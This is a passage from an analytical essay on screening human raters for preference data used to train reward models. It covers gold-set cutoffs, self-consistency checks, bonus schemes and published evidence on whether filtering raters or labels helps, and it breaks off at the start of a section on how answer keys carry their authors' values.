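The value of c is negative when the rater and the expert lean towards different responses. A low c̄ can therefore mean that the comparisons are close, or that both people find them clear but prefer different responses.

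Suppose c is 0.9 on a gold set for anyone who shares the screeners' views. One rater judges every item carefully but holds the opposite view on a fifth of them, perhaps because they prefer short answers. Their c is 0.9 on 80% of the items and −0.9 on 20%, which averages to 0.54 and gives an expected score of 77%. A second rater shares all the screeners' views but guesses on 40% of the items. Their expected score is (1 + 0.9 × 0.6)/2, also 77%. More gold comparisons would make each rater's score more precise but would not show which rater was guessing. A developer who assumes c̄ = 0.9 for everyone would conclude that the first rater was guessing on 40% of the items.

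Such stable differences appear in real data. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) split the variation in one set of human labels into parts due to the item, the annotator and the pairing of annotators. Certain pairs consistently agreed or consistently disagreed, and unclear items alone could not explain the disagreement. In such data, a rater's score depends partly on which screener wrote the answer key.

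### Checking raters against themselves

Liu and colleagues propose a check that needs no key. The developer slips some comparisons into a rater's work twice and counts how often the rater makes the same choice both times. This is the rater's self-consistency. A guesser repeats the choice half the time. A careful rater may also waver, and the model sets the probability of a changed answer at δ/2. Expected self-consistency is then

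η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

The formula is the same as the one for agreement with an expert, except that 1 − δ replaces c̄. Here A is the observed self-consistency, and the estimate of commitment is (2A − 1)/(1 − δ). Estimating commitment from repeats takes fewer items than estimating it from agreement with an expert when 1 − δ is larger than c̄, that is, when careful raters agree with themselves more than with the expert.

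The two raters both scored 77% on the gold set, but with δ = 0.1, the one who prefers short answers would repeat 95% of their choices, while the one who guesses on 40% of the tasks would repeat 77%. By the same sample-size formula, about 35 repeated comparisons are enough to tell them apart.

The formula relies on the unstated assumption that a rater who pays attention to a comparison the first time also does so the second time. If attention varies independently between showings, the rater pays attention both times with probability η², which replaces η in the formula. A rater who is careful 80% of the time would then appear careful 64% of the time.

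The size of δ matters more. Liu and colleagues expect it to be small but did not measure it. In their simulations of payment schemes, they set it to 0.02 and tried values up to 0.20. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a measurement from a study in which people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. The answers were written with and without access to personal information about them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

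If those ten people were careful throughout, 68% implies 1 − δ = 0.36, so δ is 0.64. Telling a fully committed rater from one at 80% would then take nearly 1,900 repeats per rater. This estimate is rough, because the 95% interval around 68% runs from 57% to 77% even if the comparisons are independent, and 75 answers from ten people are not fully independent. The scale also had an "about the same" option, and if a move to it counted as a change, the two-choice formula doesn't strictly apply. Some participants may also have been careless. But the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially, which should have made choices easier to repeat.

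Checking raters against their own earlier labels can still work better on such data than checking them against an expert's key, because different people may agree with each other even less than a person agrees with their own earlier labels. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled techniques of social influence in text, and later labeled some of the material a second time. Chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.44 between a person's own two rounds and about 0.32 between different people, so self-consistency has a modest advantage by this measure.

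A developer also has to disguise the repeated pairs, including by swapping the order of the responses. A rater who always clicks the left-hand response scores 100% for consistency if the pair comes back in the same order, but 0% if the responses are swapped, because the rater then picks a different response each time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this design for ratings of how similar two responses are, reversing the order after a substantial delay, and no repeated rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale.

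Swapping the order of the responses doesn't catch a rater who always picks the longer one. That rater can choose at a glance and will make the same choice in either order, which gives perfect self-consistency. A bonus for consistency would make this shortcut more attractive. Raters who consistently misunderstand the instructions also pass, as Ghafouri and colleagues note about people who always read "helpful" as "informative". A gold comparison in which the longer response is clearly wrong would catch raters who choose by length, so each kind of check catches some of what the other misses.

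When a check repeats a pair from an hour ago, a rater who recognizes it can repeat the earlier choice, even if it was a guess. Waiting longer makes this less likely but gives raters time to change their minds for good reasons. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* points out that perfect agreement between its two rounds would have ruled out any improvement in the annotators' skill. The check penalizes raters who have learned the task since the first showing and now correct an early mistake.

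## Setting the cutoff and deciding what happens to those below it

Test scores are uncertain, so a cutoff can admit a rater who guesses or reject a careful one who has an unlucky test. If the test's length is fixed, a higher cutoff makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

### How often a cutoff rejects careful raters

On a test of 20 gold comparisons with a pass mark of 15, or 75%, someone who flips a coin on every item passes about 2% of the time. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. A careful rater who matches the key at that rate in the long run would fail the test about 30% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so one of them would fail a colleague's test about 46% of the time.

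Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them answer by flipping coins. The test rejects 98 of the coin-flippers and 273 of the 900 careful raters, so careful raters make up about three quarters of those rejected. Only two of the 629 people who pass are coin-flippers. A developer who checks only the people who passed will find that almost all of them are careful and will not notice the 273 careful raters who were rejected. The share of careful raters among those rejected depends heavily on who applies, and would be 24% if half the applicants flipped coins.

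The developer can change the pass mark, the length of the test, or both:

| Pass mark | Coin-flippers who pass | Careful raters who fail | Careful raters among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 2% | 30% | 74% |
| 13 of 20 | 13% | 7% | 41% |
| 30 of 40 | 0.1% | 30% | 73% |
| 27 of 40 | 2% | 6% | 35% |

Doubling the number of test items while keeping the pass mark at 75% does not help careful raters, because the mark is so close to their long-run rate of 77%. Even with 100 items and a mark of 75, about 27% of them would fail. A longer test helps because it lets the developer lower the mark. A mark of 27 out of 40 keeps out as many coin-flippers as 15 out of 20, but rejects only a fifth as many careful raters.

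Among the 1,000 applicants, about 133 careful raters and four coin-flippers would score exactly 14 out of 20, one item below the original mark. Setting the mark at 15 rather than 14 therefore makes sense only if admitting a coin-flipper does at least 36 times as much harm as rejecting a careful rater. Only applicants who score 11 or below are more likely to be coin-flippers than careful raters.

A developer could defend a ratio of 36. A coin-flipper may produce thousands of useless labels before anyone notices, while replacing a rejected applicant takes only one more test if plenty of people are waiting. But this reasoning holds only if the next careful applicant is as good as the one rejected. If careful people who score low tend to have less common preferences, the replacement will supply different data.

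Coin-flippers are also the easiest careless raters to catch. On the same comparisons, someone who guesses on 40% of the tasks and is careful on the rest would match the key 66% of the time. They would pass a cutoff of 15 out of 20 about 28% of the time, 13 out of 20 about 64% of the time, and 27 out of 40 about half the time. A lower cutoff therefore excludes fewer careful raters but passes more half-careful ones. No cutoff separates these two groups well on a short test of ordinary comparisons. Clearer gold comparisons would help because they widen the gap between the groups' match rates.

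### Cutoffs that developers have published

The best-documented cutoffs for preference data date from 2020 to 2023 and describe how those teams worked at the time.

| Project | Standard for the rater's answers | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization, 2020 | Researchers' choices | A minimum for agreement and speed, with no figure given |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Researchers' labels and rankings | About 75% agreement |
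| Anthropic assistant, 2022 | None | No cutoff on agreement |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Meta's criteria and team members' answers | 80% on one test, 27 of 31 on another |
| Instruction backtranslation, 2023 | Unanimous choices of four researchers | Above 85% on ten items |

For InstructGPT, its project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selecting them on four criteria. The first two were how closely candidates agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text, such as toxic or political material, and when ranking several responses to the same prompt. The researchers also graded, from 1 to 7, the responses candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

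The cutoffs were 75% agreement on the flags and on the rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the writing. OpenAI called them soft because it made the final choice by judgement. It used the fourth criterion because it wanted a team that could recognize sensitive speech about many different groups but could not legally hire by demographic category. In its account of the screening, OpenAI does not explain why it chose 75% or 6. The contractors who labeled the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the cutoff for rankings was close to the agreement rate among people already hired. The screening items may have been easier than the real work, in which case the cutoff was less strict than this comparison suggests.

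Meta gave four tests to candidate raters for Llama 2. One had the 31 questions on grading and ranking, and another had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing. To pass the 42-question test, candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 on the written examples. In the last test, they wrote responses to at least six of 18 prompts and needed an average score above 4. Meta does not explain these numbers in its description of the tests either.

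The mark of 27 out of 31 is stricter than it may appear. A candidate who would match the team on 90% of such questions in the long run still has about a 19% chance of failing. Requiring candidates to pass several tests excludes more of the good ones. If a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of four tests, and the results are independent, only 41% of good candidates pass all four. In practice the figure would be higher, because someone who does well on one test will often do well on the next.

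The instruction backtranslation project counted a choice of "neither" as half an agreement. To exceed 85% on ten items, an applicant could lose at most one point. A person whose long-run agreement with the panel was 90% would fail about 26% of the time. That failure rate cannot explain why only 29 of 1,000 applicants got through. Either most applicants agreed with the panel far less often, or the researchers rejected many of them because of the written reasons they gave. The project also required candidates on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to have an approval rate of at least 99% on past work. Unusually, the project tested one further requirement, the platform's "Master" status, and dropped it after finding that Masters cost more and did not do significantly better work.

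When Anthropic trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless in 2022, it selected raters by the quality of their writing rather than by agreement. About 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, so staff read their conversations with the model and kept working with those who wrote varied, sophisticated dialogues. They also banned a few people whose work was very poor. The company guessed that good writers would be good judges, and hoped that a larger, more diverse dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more closely checked one.

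Anthropic later measured an average agreement of about 63% between its researchers and these raters. A rater with that long-run rate would pass a test requiring 15 correct answers out of 20 only 19% of the time, so Anthropic had kept people whom other developers would have rejected by the usual standard. The figure alone does not show whether these raters were careless, because Anthropic had deliberately let them use their own ideas of helpfulness and harmfulness.

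*Eye of Judgement* (2025), a benchmark for Russian-speaking language models, tested annotators before the main work. When an annotator's score differed from the reference, a supervisor in that subject read their comments to see how far apart the two judgements were. This takes longer than counting matches, but it makes exclusion less mechanical and gives careful annotators who disagree with the reference a chance to be understood.

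In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), the researchers left exclusions to a separate team that recruited and managed the raters, who were outside contractors with degrees in the subjects of the documents they graded. The team could exclude someone for failing attention checks or for low agreement with others, but not for reasons involving either of the study's two metrics. It excluded one person. The researchers reported their main result both without that person's 14 reviews (72.4%) and with them (72.3%). This comparison shows that they did not get their result by removing someone, but it is weak evidence about exclusion in general, because 14 reviews could hardly have changed a result based on 933 others.

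### Relative cutoffs and cutoffs for single labels

Some projects compare raters with one another instead of with a fixed cutoff. OpenAI's summarization team kept good labelers throughout the project and fired the lowest performers. A relative cutoff always removes someone, however good the raters are. Suppose 20 equally careful raters each have a long-run agreement rate of 77%, and the developer scores each on 100 comparisons. By chance, the lowest score will average about 69%. Dismissing the bottom quarter would remove five raters, although none of them is worse than the rest.

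The same OpenAI team also applied a cutoff to labels rather than people. Labelers marked each choice on a nine-point scale, where the ends meant strong confidence in one summary or the other. For each labeler, the team found the level of confidence above which it expected the person's choices to agree with researchers 80% of the time on average. That level might include any clear preference for one labeler but only the ends of the scale for another. When choosing between reward models, the team tested them only on labels above these thresholds. This adjusts for people who use the scale differently, and it keeps the confident choices of a labeler whose overall agreement is low. But the standard is still agreement with the researchers, so if a labeler confidently prefers something else, those labels will be excluded.

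### Feedback and calibration rounds

Before firing a labeler, a developer can try to improve their work. New labelers on the summarization project went through paid training, where on some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. In the main work, 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, and the team could show labelers the cases on which they had disagreed. Labelers could also discuss hard comparisons in a chat room, during office hours and on occasional video calls.

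Smaller projects often use a calibration round, in which everyone labels the same few items alone and then meets to discuss the differences. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of advice from language models, two raters scored ten responses on scales from 0 to 3. They discussed every gap of two points or more and agreed on how to handle recurring ambiguities. Nobody graded the round, so raters had no reason to hide an unusual reading of the instructions. The protocol also included a check for systematic bias, such as a rater always scoring too low on one scale. With two raters, though, a gap does not show whether one is too low or the other too high.

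*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure at Salesforce. Three raters scored five recorded conversations on eight scales, such as speech clarity. They then met with a moderator and agreed on how to interpret the rubric, without changing its wording, before separately rating 209 recordings.

The three raters still disagreed after the meeting. One rater's average for speech clarity was 3.74 out of 5 and another's was 4.85. Chance-corrected agreement ranged from −0.15 to 0.08 across the eight scales, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Sayyad and colleagues attribute such low values to scores bunched near the top of the scale, which leave little variation to agree about. That is a fair explanation for some scales, but it doesn't explain a gap of more than a point between two raters' averages.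 On two other scales, the researchers concluded that people disagreed about what the rubric meant, which the meeting was supposed to settle.

Experience does not remove the differences either. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025), four people with extensive data science experience ranked reports about charts under a protocol that included rater calibration. Their agreement ranged from 0.51 to 0.65 on a measure where 1 means identical rankings.

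### Better judgement or conformity

Agreement sometimes rises after a calibration round. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) had two annotators answer three yes-or-no questions about each of 120 recordings of AI agents at work. They agreed on the answer to one question for only 65% of the recordings. After recalibration, both independently answered that question again for all 120 recordings, and agreement rose to 74.2%, an increase of 11 recordings.

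That gain is hard to interpret. Each annotator answered "yes" at least 69% of the time in the second round, and kappa was only 0.31. Two people can agree more often just because both say "yes" more often. If each says "yes" to 60% of the items at random, they agree 52% of the time. If each raises that to 75%, they agree 62.5% of the time, a gain of more than ten points without any better judgement. Comparing kappa before and after the discussion would show whether this happened.

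Annotators who are retested after training may also score better because they remember what the group decided. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) had seven annotators code a calibration set, attend a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and then code a second round. It measured each person's improvement as the change in agreement with three experts. Comparing annotators with experts is better than measuring agreement within the group, because the seven could agree on a shared mistake. But if the second round repeats items from the workshop, annotators can match the experts from memory, so new items are needed to test whether they have learned something general.

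On questions of preference, even testing raters on new items cannot distinguish judgement from convention. If a group of raters settles on the rule that the shorter of two good answers is better, they will agree more often on new comparisons and match any key whose author has the same taste. A developer could test for this by calibrating two groups separately. If agreement rises within each group but not between them, each has learned its own convention. If it also rises between them, the discussions probably clarified something in the instructions that had confused both groups.

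*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) limits discussion to the pilot stage, where it is most useful. Annotators worked through about 50 items to find unclear or missing rules, and the researchers revised the guidelines. Five people then labeled each item independently, and the researchers treated their remaining disagreements as real differences. All five chose different labels on only about 1% of items, which the paper presents as evidence that the revised guidelines were clear.

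This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an instruction with two possible readings would split five people into two groups, not five. The order of work still makes sense for preference data. Raters can agree on what "helpful" means in the instructions before they start, then judge for themselves whether the long necklace answer is more helpful than the short one.

### Paying a bonus at the cutoff

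A developer can keep everyone and use the cutoff to decide who gets a bonus. This gives raters a reason to take care, but mainly just enough to pass. Liu and colleagues, who proposed checking raters against themselves, analyse this with a standard economic model. In the model, the developer cannot see a rater's commitment η, the share of tasks judged with care, and can base pay only on the results of n checks. Care takes effort, and each increase in care takes at least as much effort as the last. The rater chooses the η that best balances pay against effort.

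Under a bonus scheme, extra care benefits a rater only by raising the chance of passing. That chance barely changes when the rater's expected score is far from the pass mark, but it changes quickly near the mark, within a range that narrows as the test gets longer. A rater who intends to pass will therefore add care until the increase in the chance of a bonus no longer justifies the extra effort. This happens a little above the mark, at a distance that shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n) as the number of comparisons in the test, n, grows.

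A numerical example shows the effect. Let the gold set be clear enough that the expected score is (1 + 0.9η)/2, and set the pass mark at 75%, which corresponds to η = 0.56. Let the bonus be worth 1 to the rater and the effort cost η²/2, so that full care would cost half the bonus. The rater's best choice is then:

| Checks | Share of tasks judged with care | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 78% | 85% |
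| 100 | 72% | 82% |
| 400 | 66% | 80% |

A rater who faces only 20 checks needs a margin against bad luck, but one who faces 400 can safely put in less effort because luck matters less. In their work on choosing gold comparisons, Liu and colleagues describe this as the rater "shrinking" effort towards the edge of the rejection region. So a more accurate test can lead to less careful work if the developer leaves the bonus and the pass mark unchanged.

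The developer can respond by raising the cutoff or changing the bonus, and the main mathematical result assumes it makes the best such response. The result measures the shortfall between what the developer gains, meaning the value of the data minus the pay, and what it would gain if it could observe raters' care directly. With a bonus for reaching a cutoff, the shortfall decreases only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. If pay rises linearly with the score, the shortfall decreases in proportion to 1/n, and Liu and colleagues prove that no payment scheme can achieve a faster rate. Going from 25 to 100 checks would divide the shortfall by about 2.4 under the bonus and by 4 under linear pay.

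The shortfall arises because raters in the model dislike uncertain pay, so the developer has to compensate them for the chance of doing good work and still missing the bonus. That chance falls slowly as the test gets longer, because raters let their effort drop closer to the passing mark. It would fall exponentially if they kept their effort fixed at a level safely above the mark. Under linear pay, one unlucky answer costs a rater only a small amount, not the whole bonus.

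Clearer gold comparisons help under both schemes. In the formulas, n is multiplied by the information each check gives about care:

I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

Here c is the clarity of the comparisons and η is the level of care the developer would choose if it could observe care. The OpenAI researchers' agreement implies that c is 0.46. With η = 0.8, I is about 0.24 at that clarity and 1.7 when c is 0.9, so one clear comparison is worth about seven ordinary ones.

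These results depend on raters disliking risk. If raters cared only about average pay, linear pay would remove the shortfall even with a single check. The results also describe how fast the shortfall decreases, not how large it is, so they don't establish which scheme is better for a particular test of 20 items. In simulations with plausible costs, though, Liu and colleagues found that the shortfall decreased faster under linear pay as checks were added.

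In the model, raters can earn more only by taking more care. Real raters can also choose the responses the screeners seem to prefer, and those with less common tastes gain the most by doing this. The careful rater who held the opposite view on a fifth of a clear gold set scored 77%, while careful raters who shared the screeners' views scored 95%. If pay is proportional to the score, this rater earns about a fifth less for equally careful work. If raters get a bonus for answering at least 15 of 20 gold comparisons correctly, this rater misses it 30% of the time, while the others almost never do.

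## Whether removing low-scoring raters improves the reward model

Excluding raters costs money and loses some careful people, so it is worthwhile only if the reward model improves. In theory, it should improve if the people removed were mostly guessing. Direct evidence is scarce, and the best-known attempt found no benefit.

### How guessing flattens a preference

Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer response A to response B, and a share g of all labels are coin flips. The share of labels that favour A is then 0.8(1 − g) + 0.5g. The last column below shows how many labels are needed to establish, at a fixed confidence level, that most people prefer A.

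| Guesses among the labels | Labels favouring A | Fitted score difference | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 | 1× |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.9× |
| 40% | 68% | 0.75 | 3.8× |
| 60% | 62% | 0.49 | 9.2× |
| All | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Guessing shrinks the measured preference for A over B. With enough labels, the reward model still scores A higher, but the smaller gap means that training changes the language model's behaviour less. With few labels, chance can put B ahead. If 40% of labels are guesses, 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 265 careful ones. Deleting every guess would leave 600 careful labels, more than doubling the useful information.

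Raters who are careful only some of the time are a harder case, because their labels still carry some information. Suppose a fifth of the raters are careful on a share η of their tasks and guess on the others, while the remaining raters are always careful. By the same measure, removing that fifth helps on an 80–20 comparison only if η is below about 64%. On a closer 60–40 comparison, it helps only if η is below about 49%, so a rater who guesses nearly half the time is still worth keeping.

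These figures assume that errors are random, but a rater who always picks the longer response makes errors that consistently favor length. If a fifth of raters do this, A's share falls to 64% when B is longer and rises to 84% when A is longer. The reward model then learns to reward length, and more labels from the same people will not correct it.

### Experiments with added noise

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the effect of wrong labels by adding them on purpose. They trained a large reward model, treated its judgments as correct, and used it to label pairs of responses from a smaller language model, with errors introduced at a chosen rate. They then trained the smaller model on those labels with DPO and counted how often the large reward model scored the new outputs above the old ones.

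When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of label error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% error but did harm at 50%.

A coin flip is wrong half the time, so an error rate of 30% corresponds to guessing on 60% of the labels. If guesses make up a tenth of a developer's labels, removing them all lowers the error rate by 5 points. If the error rate starts below 30%, these results suggest that win rate would rise by less than 5 points, before subtracting the loss from having fewer labels.

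The experiment tried three kinds of noise, which did similar harm when applied at the same rate. None of them favoured one type of response, so the result doesn't cover a habit that raters share, such as choosing by length. Gao and colleagues cite error rates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers on one benchmark. They define an error as a departure from a reference such as an expert's choice, so these rates can include differences of taste.

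A newer simulation gave similar but less consistent results. *Users as Annotators* simulated 400 users who answered some comparisons carefully and guessed on the rest. They were careful 82% of the time on average in one version and 75% in another. With a Qwen model and one set of prompts, training on the less careful users' answers produced a model that beat its starting point 58% of the time, compared with 63% for the more careful users. With another set of prompts, the win rate was 67% in both versions.

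### OpenAI's attempts to filter its labels

In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues report that their attempts to filter real raters' labels "generally hurt reward model accuracy." Labels that raters had marked as low-confidence were less useful for training the reward model than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding raters with poorer agreement rates did not help either.

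The break-even calculation may explain this. Agreement with researchers averaged about 73%, ranging from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the strongest on the easiest. Corrected for chance, 65% becomes 0.30 and 73% becomes 0.46, a ratio of about 0.65. If carelessness caused the whole difference, the weakest labelers took about 65% as much care as the average labeler, which is around or above the break-even point. Harder comparisons caused some of the difference, so the weakest labelers were probably more careful than that.

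The result does not show that a project can skip screening entirely. The team had already dropped its weakest labelers, so the ones it excluded in these experiments were probably fairly good. It also gave no figures for the experiments and could have missed a small benefit.

Dropping raters who disagreed with the researchers did not improve the reward model. This finding is stronger if the team judged its filtering experiments on the high-confidence labels it used to choose between reward models, because that test would have favoured raters who agreed with the researchers.

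### One label each or three votes

Filtering out low-scoring raters raises average label quality but leaves fewer labels. Developers face the same tradeoff when deciding how many people should judge each comparison. In the summarization project, taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

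A rough calculation supports labelling more comparisons once each instead of taking a majority vote of three labels on fewer. For close comparisons, the information in a label is roughly proportional to the square of its chance-corrected agreement. One majority vote is then worth 0.54² = 0.29, while three single labels on different comparisons are worth 3 × 0.44² = 0.58. Spreading the labels out therefore gives about twice as much information for the same number of judgements. This assumes that new comparisons cost little to produce and that the reward model can generalize from one comparison to another. Voting makes more sense for a test set or an answer key, where every item has to be reliable on its own.

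Voting also helped less than it would have if the labelers' disagreements with researchers were independent mistakes. If each labeler independently had a 72% chance of matching the researchers on every comparison, a majority of three would match them 81% of the time. The actual figure was 77%, which suggests that some comparisons were close calls or that labelers as a group tended to judge differently from the researchers, problems that more votes do not fix.

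### Screened and unscreened labelers for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) offers a rare comparison between labelers who passed a screening test and labelers who never took one. The screened labelers produced InstructGPT's training data. OpenAI hired the unscreened group from the same vendors and used them only for evaluation. The screened labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (± 1.5), and the unscreened ones 77.3% (± 1.3).

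If unscreened labelers were much more careless than screened ones, they should have agreed with each other less often. They agreed 77.3% of the time, which means at most about 26% of their labels were independent guesses, even if careful labelers never disagreed. So the group cannot have been mostly people clicking at random.

The figures do not show that the unscreened labelers were better, since they may have judged easier comparisons or shared a shortcut such as preferring long answers. The screening also tested for sensitivity to harmful content across different groups of people, and a team chosen that way might well disagree more. Even so, a developer cannot use these figures to claim that screening made the labels more consistent.

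The unscreened labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened ones. The screened group's preferences therefore generalized to the unscreened group to some extent, though GPT-3 was an easy model to beat.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether reward models generalise to new labelers. They split their training labelers into five groups and, for each group, trained a reward model on the other four and tested it on the one left out. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in their training data and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The 72.4% is close to the rate at which one labeler agreed with another. The 2.8-point drop suggests that a reward model learns a little that is specific to its training labelers.

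Everyone in this experiment had passed the screening, so a developer cannot learn from it what the rejected applicants' labels would have added. To find out, the developer could train one reward model on labels from people who passed and another on the same number of labels from people who failed. It would then need to test both models on new labels from both groups.

### When the filter and the test share a standard

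Later studies report larger gains from filtering, but most remove individual labels rather than raters. Many also evaluate the result by a standard close to the one used to choose what to remove. If a developer deletes every label that a judge rejects and then has the same judge grade the trained model, a better grade is unsurprising and only weak evidence that users would prefer the model.

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels in HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with the rankings of eight public reward models. None of the models ranked the human's choice higher on 7% of the pairs, and only one to three did on another 19%. Some of these labels look like plain mistakes. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the recorded choice was a response that suggested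 talking with the dog to find out what it needed. The rejected response suggested a bed and toys.

The team flipped the labels that all eight models rejected. It deleted the harmlessness pairs on which only one to three models agreed with the human label, because both responses were often bad. It kept the other contested pairs because it attributed them to differences of taste.

A model trained on the original data predicted 72% of the labels in its test set, and one trained on the cleaned data predicted 83%. But the models had different test sets, and the cleaning had changed the second one. If the test data had the same mix of pairs as the whole dataset, cleaning could have raised the original model's score from 72% to about 82% without any new training. This would happen if its predictions matched the committee's choice on every flipped label and were right on half the deleted pairs. Cleaning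 the test set could therefore account for nearly all of the gain.

The team also had GPT-4o compare the two models' responses to 100 prompts, and the model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. This is better evidence because GPT-4o was not used in the cleaning, but it is not fully independent, since some public reward models were trained on labels from GPT-4.

A larger comparison from the same university found much less consistent benefits. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets and scored the trained models with a reward model that none of the methods had used:

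| Dataset | Score without cleaning | Methods that scored lower | Score after majority-vote removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 6.00 | 5 of 13 | 7.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 10 of 13 | 4.25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 7 of 13 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 8 of 13 | 6.83 |

Cleaning lowered the score in 30 of the 52 cases. Only one method raised it on all four datasets. That method deleted a pair when more than half of six reward models ranked the two responses in the opposite order to the human label. The scoring model was not one of the six, but it was the same kind of model and may favor similar responses.

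The methods did better when GPT-4o was the judge. On UltraFeedback, every method won or tied at least 58% of the time, including the ten that lowered the score. Because ties count in favour of the cleaned data, even a method with no effect would exceed 50%, so the 77% in the earlier study is less impressive than it seems.

Flipping the labels that the majority rejected worked much worse than deleting those pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping scored 3.18 and deletion scored 8.48. If most of those labels had been simple mistakes, flipping them should have helped. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the rejected pairs from HelpSteer2, they found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings and requests to describe a product without supplying any data about it. A developer can delete such prompts without excluding any rater.

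Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20% to 30% of the data is best, but their scores support this only weakly. They varied the amount removed for two methods on four datasets, and the reward-model score peaked in that range for three of the eight combinations.

Another approach is to keep the pairs whose two responses a reward model scores most differently. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on HH, then trained a new one on the pairs with the largest score gaps. The new model was about as accurate as the first on human choices it had not seen, but its "calibrated accuracy", the average probability it gave to the human's choice, improved. That average can rise just because training on clear pairs makes a model more confident.

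The language models trained with these reward models did improve, as judged by GPT-4. With the best 60% of the data, a Llama-2 model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses rose from 80% to 90%. But the filter had favoured pairs on which GPT-4's choice matched the human label, and the same model family then graded the result. In a sample, GPT-4's choice matched 83% of the human labels in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest gaps.

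Lin and colleagues also trained on random subsets of the data, and the Llama-2 model did as well with 40% of it as with all of it. Performance fell when they filtered too heavily, which they attribute to the reward model learning a simplified version of people's preferences.

### Filtering people without an answer key

Like a gold test, the method in *Users as Annotators* removes people, but it identifies them without an answer key. Each user compares a response from a stronger model, A, with one from a weaker model, B. If careful users choose A with probability μ on average, a user with commitment η chooses A with probability 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2), the same formula as for raters on gold comparisons. If μ is 0.74 and a user chooses A 62% of the time, then η = 0.12/0.24 = 0.5.

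A few dozen choices give only a rough estimate, so the method also uses what it learns about the other users. It starts with a guess about how care varies across the whole group and alternates between two steps:

1. It estimates each user's η from that user's choices and the current guess about the group.
2. It revises the guess about the group to fit those estimates.

It repeats the steps until the numbers settle. This procedure is called expectation-maximisation.

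In the simulation with 400 users, the researchers kept the 80% who appeared most careful. On one set of prompts, this raised the trained model's win rate from 63% to 67% with the more careful group of users and from 58% to 64% with the less careful group. When both responses came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and filtering brought no improvement. Selecting users by their true level of care would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

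In this simulation, careful users always chose the response that a reward model scored higher, and reward-model scores also decided which trained model won. This fairly tests whether the method can find people who guess, but it leaves out careful users who prefer the weaker model's style. Such a user might choose the stronger model's response only half the time, and the method would treat them as guessing. Real careful users also sometimes disagree, which makes removing half-careful users less worthwhile.

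The study included two tests that did not depend on the reward model, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics. Filtering raised Qwen's scores by 0.4 to 2.5 points, while some of Llama's scores rose and others fell. Neither test measures whether people prefer the responses.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, checked whether people contradicted themselves. They recruited 60 people to compare images from two systems, one using the original prompt and the other using the same words in scrambled order. For each of four comparisons, participants separately gave the percentage chance that each system was better. The researchers excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110% even once, as well as non-native English speakers and people who took part more than once. These rules removed 31 of the 60.

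After the exclusions, the average answers to the two questions came much closer to adding up to 100%. This is partly circular, because the filter had removed people whose answers added up to too much. The remaining participants also preferred the images from the original prompts more strongly, which is better evidence because the researchers had a separate reason to expect those images to be better. But participants already preferred those images on average before anyone was excluded, and the study did not train a reward model on the answers.

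The check can also remove raters who judge the images carefully but misunderstand percentages, and it will pass anyone who answers 50% to every question without looking at the images.

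## How an answer key carries the values of those who wrote it

Removing low scorers can help a reward model if they were guessing. If they were careful and disagreed with the answer key, it takes their preferences out of the data. This can happen without anyone intending it:

1. Some gold comparisons are contested, so careful people with different tastes or values choose different responses.
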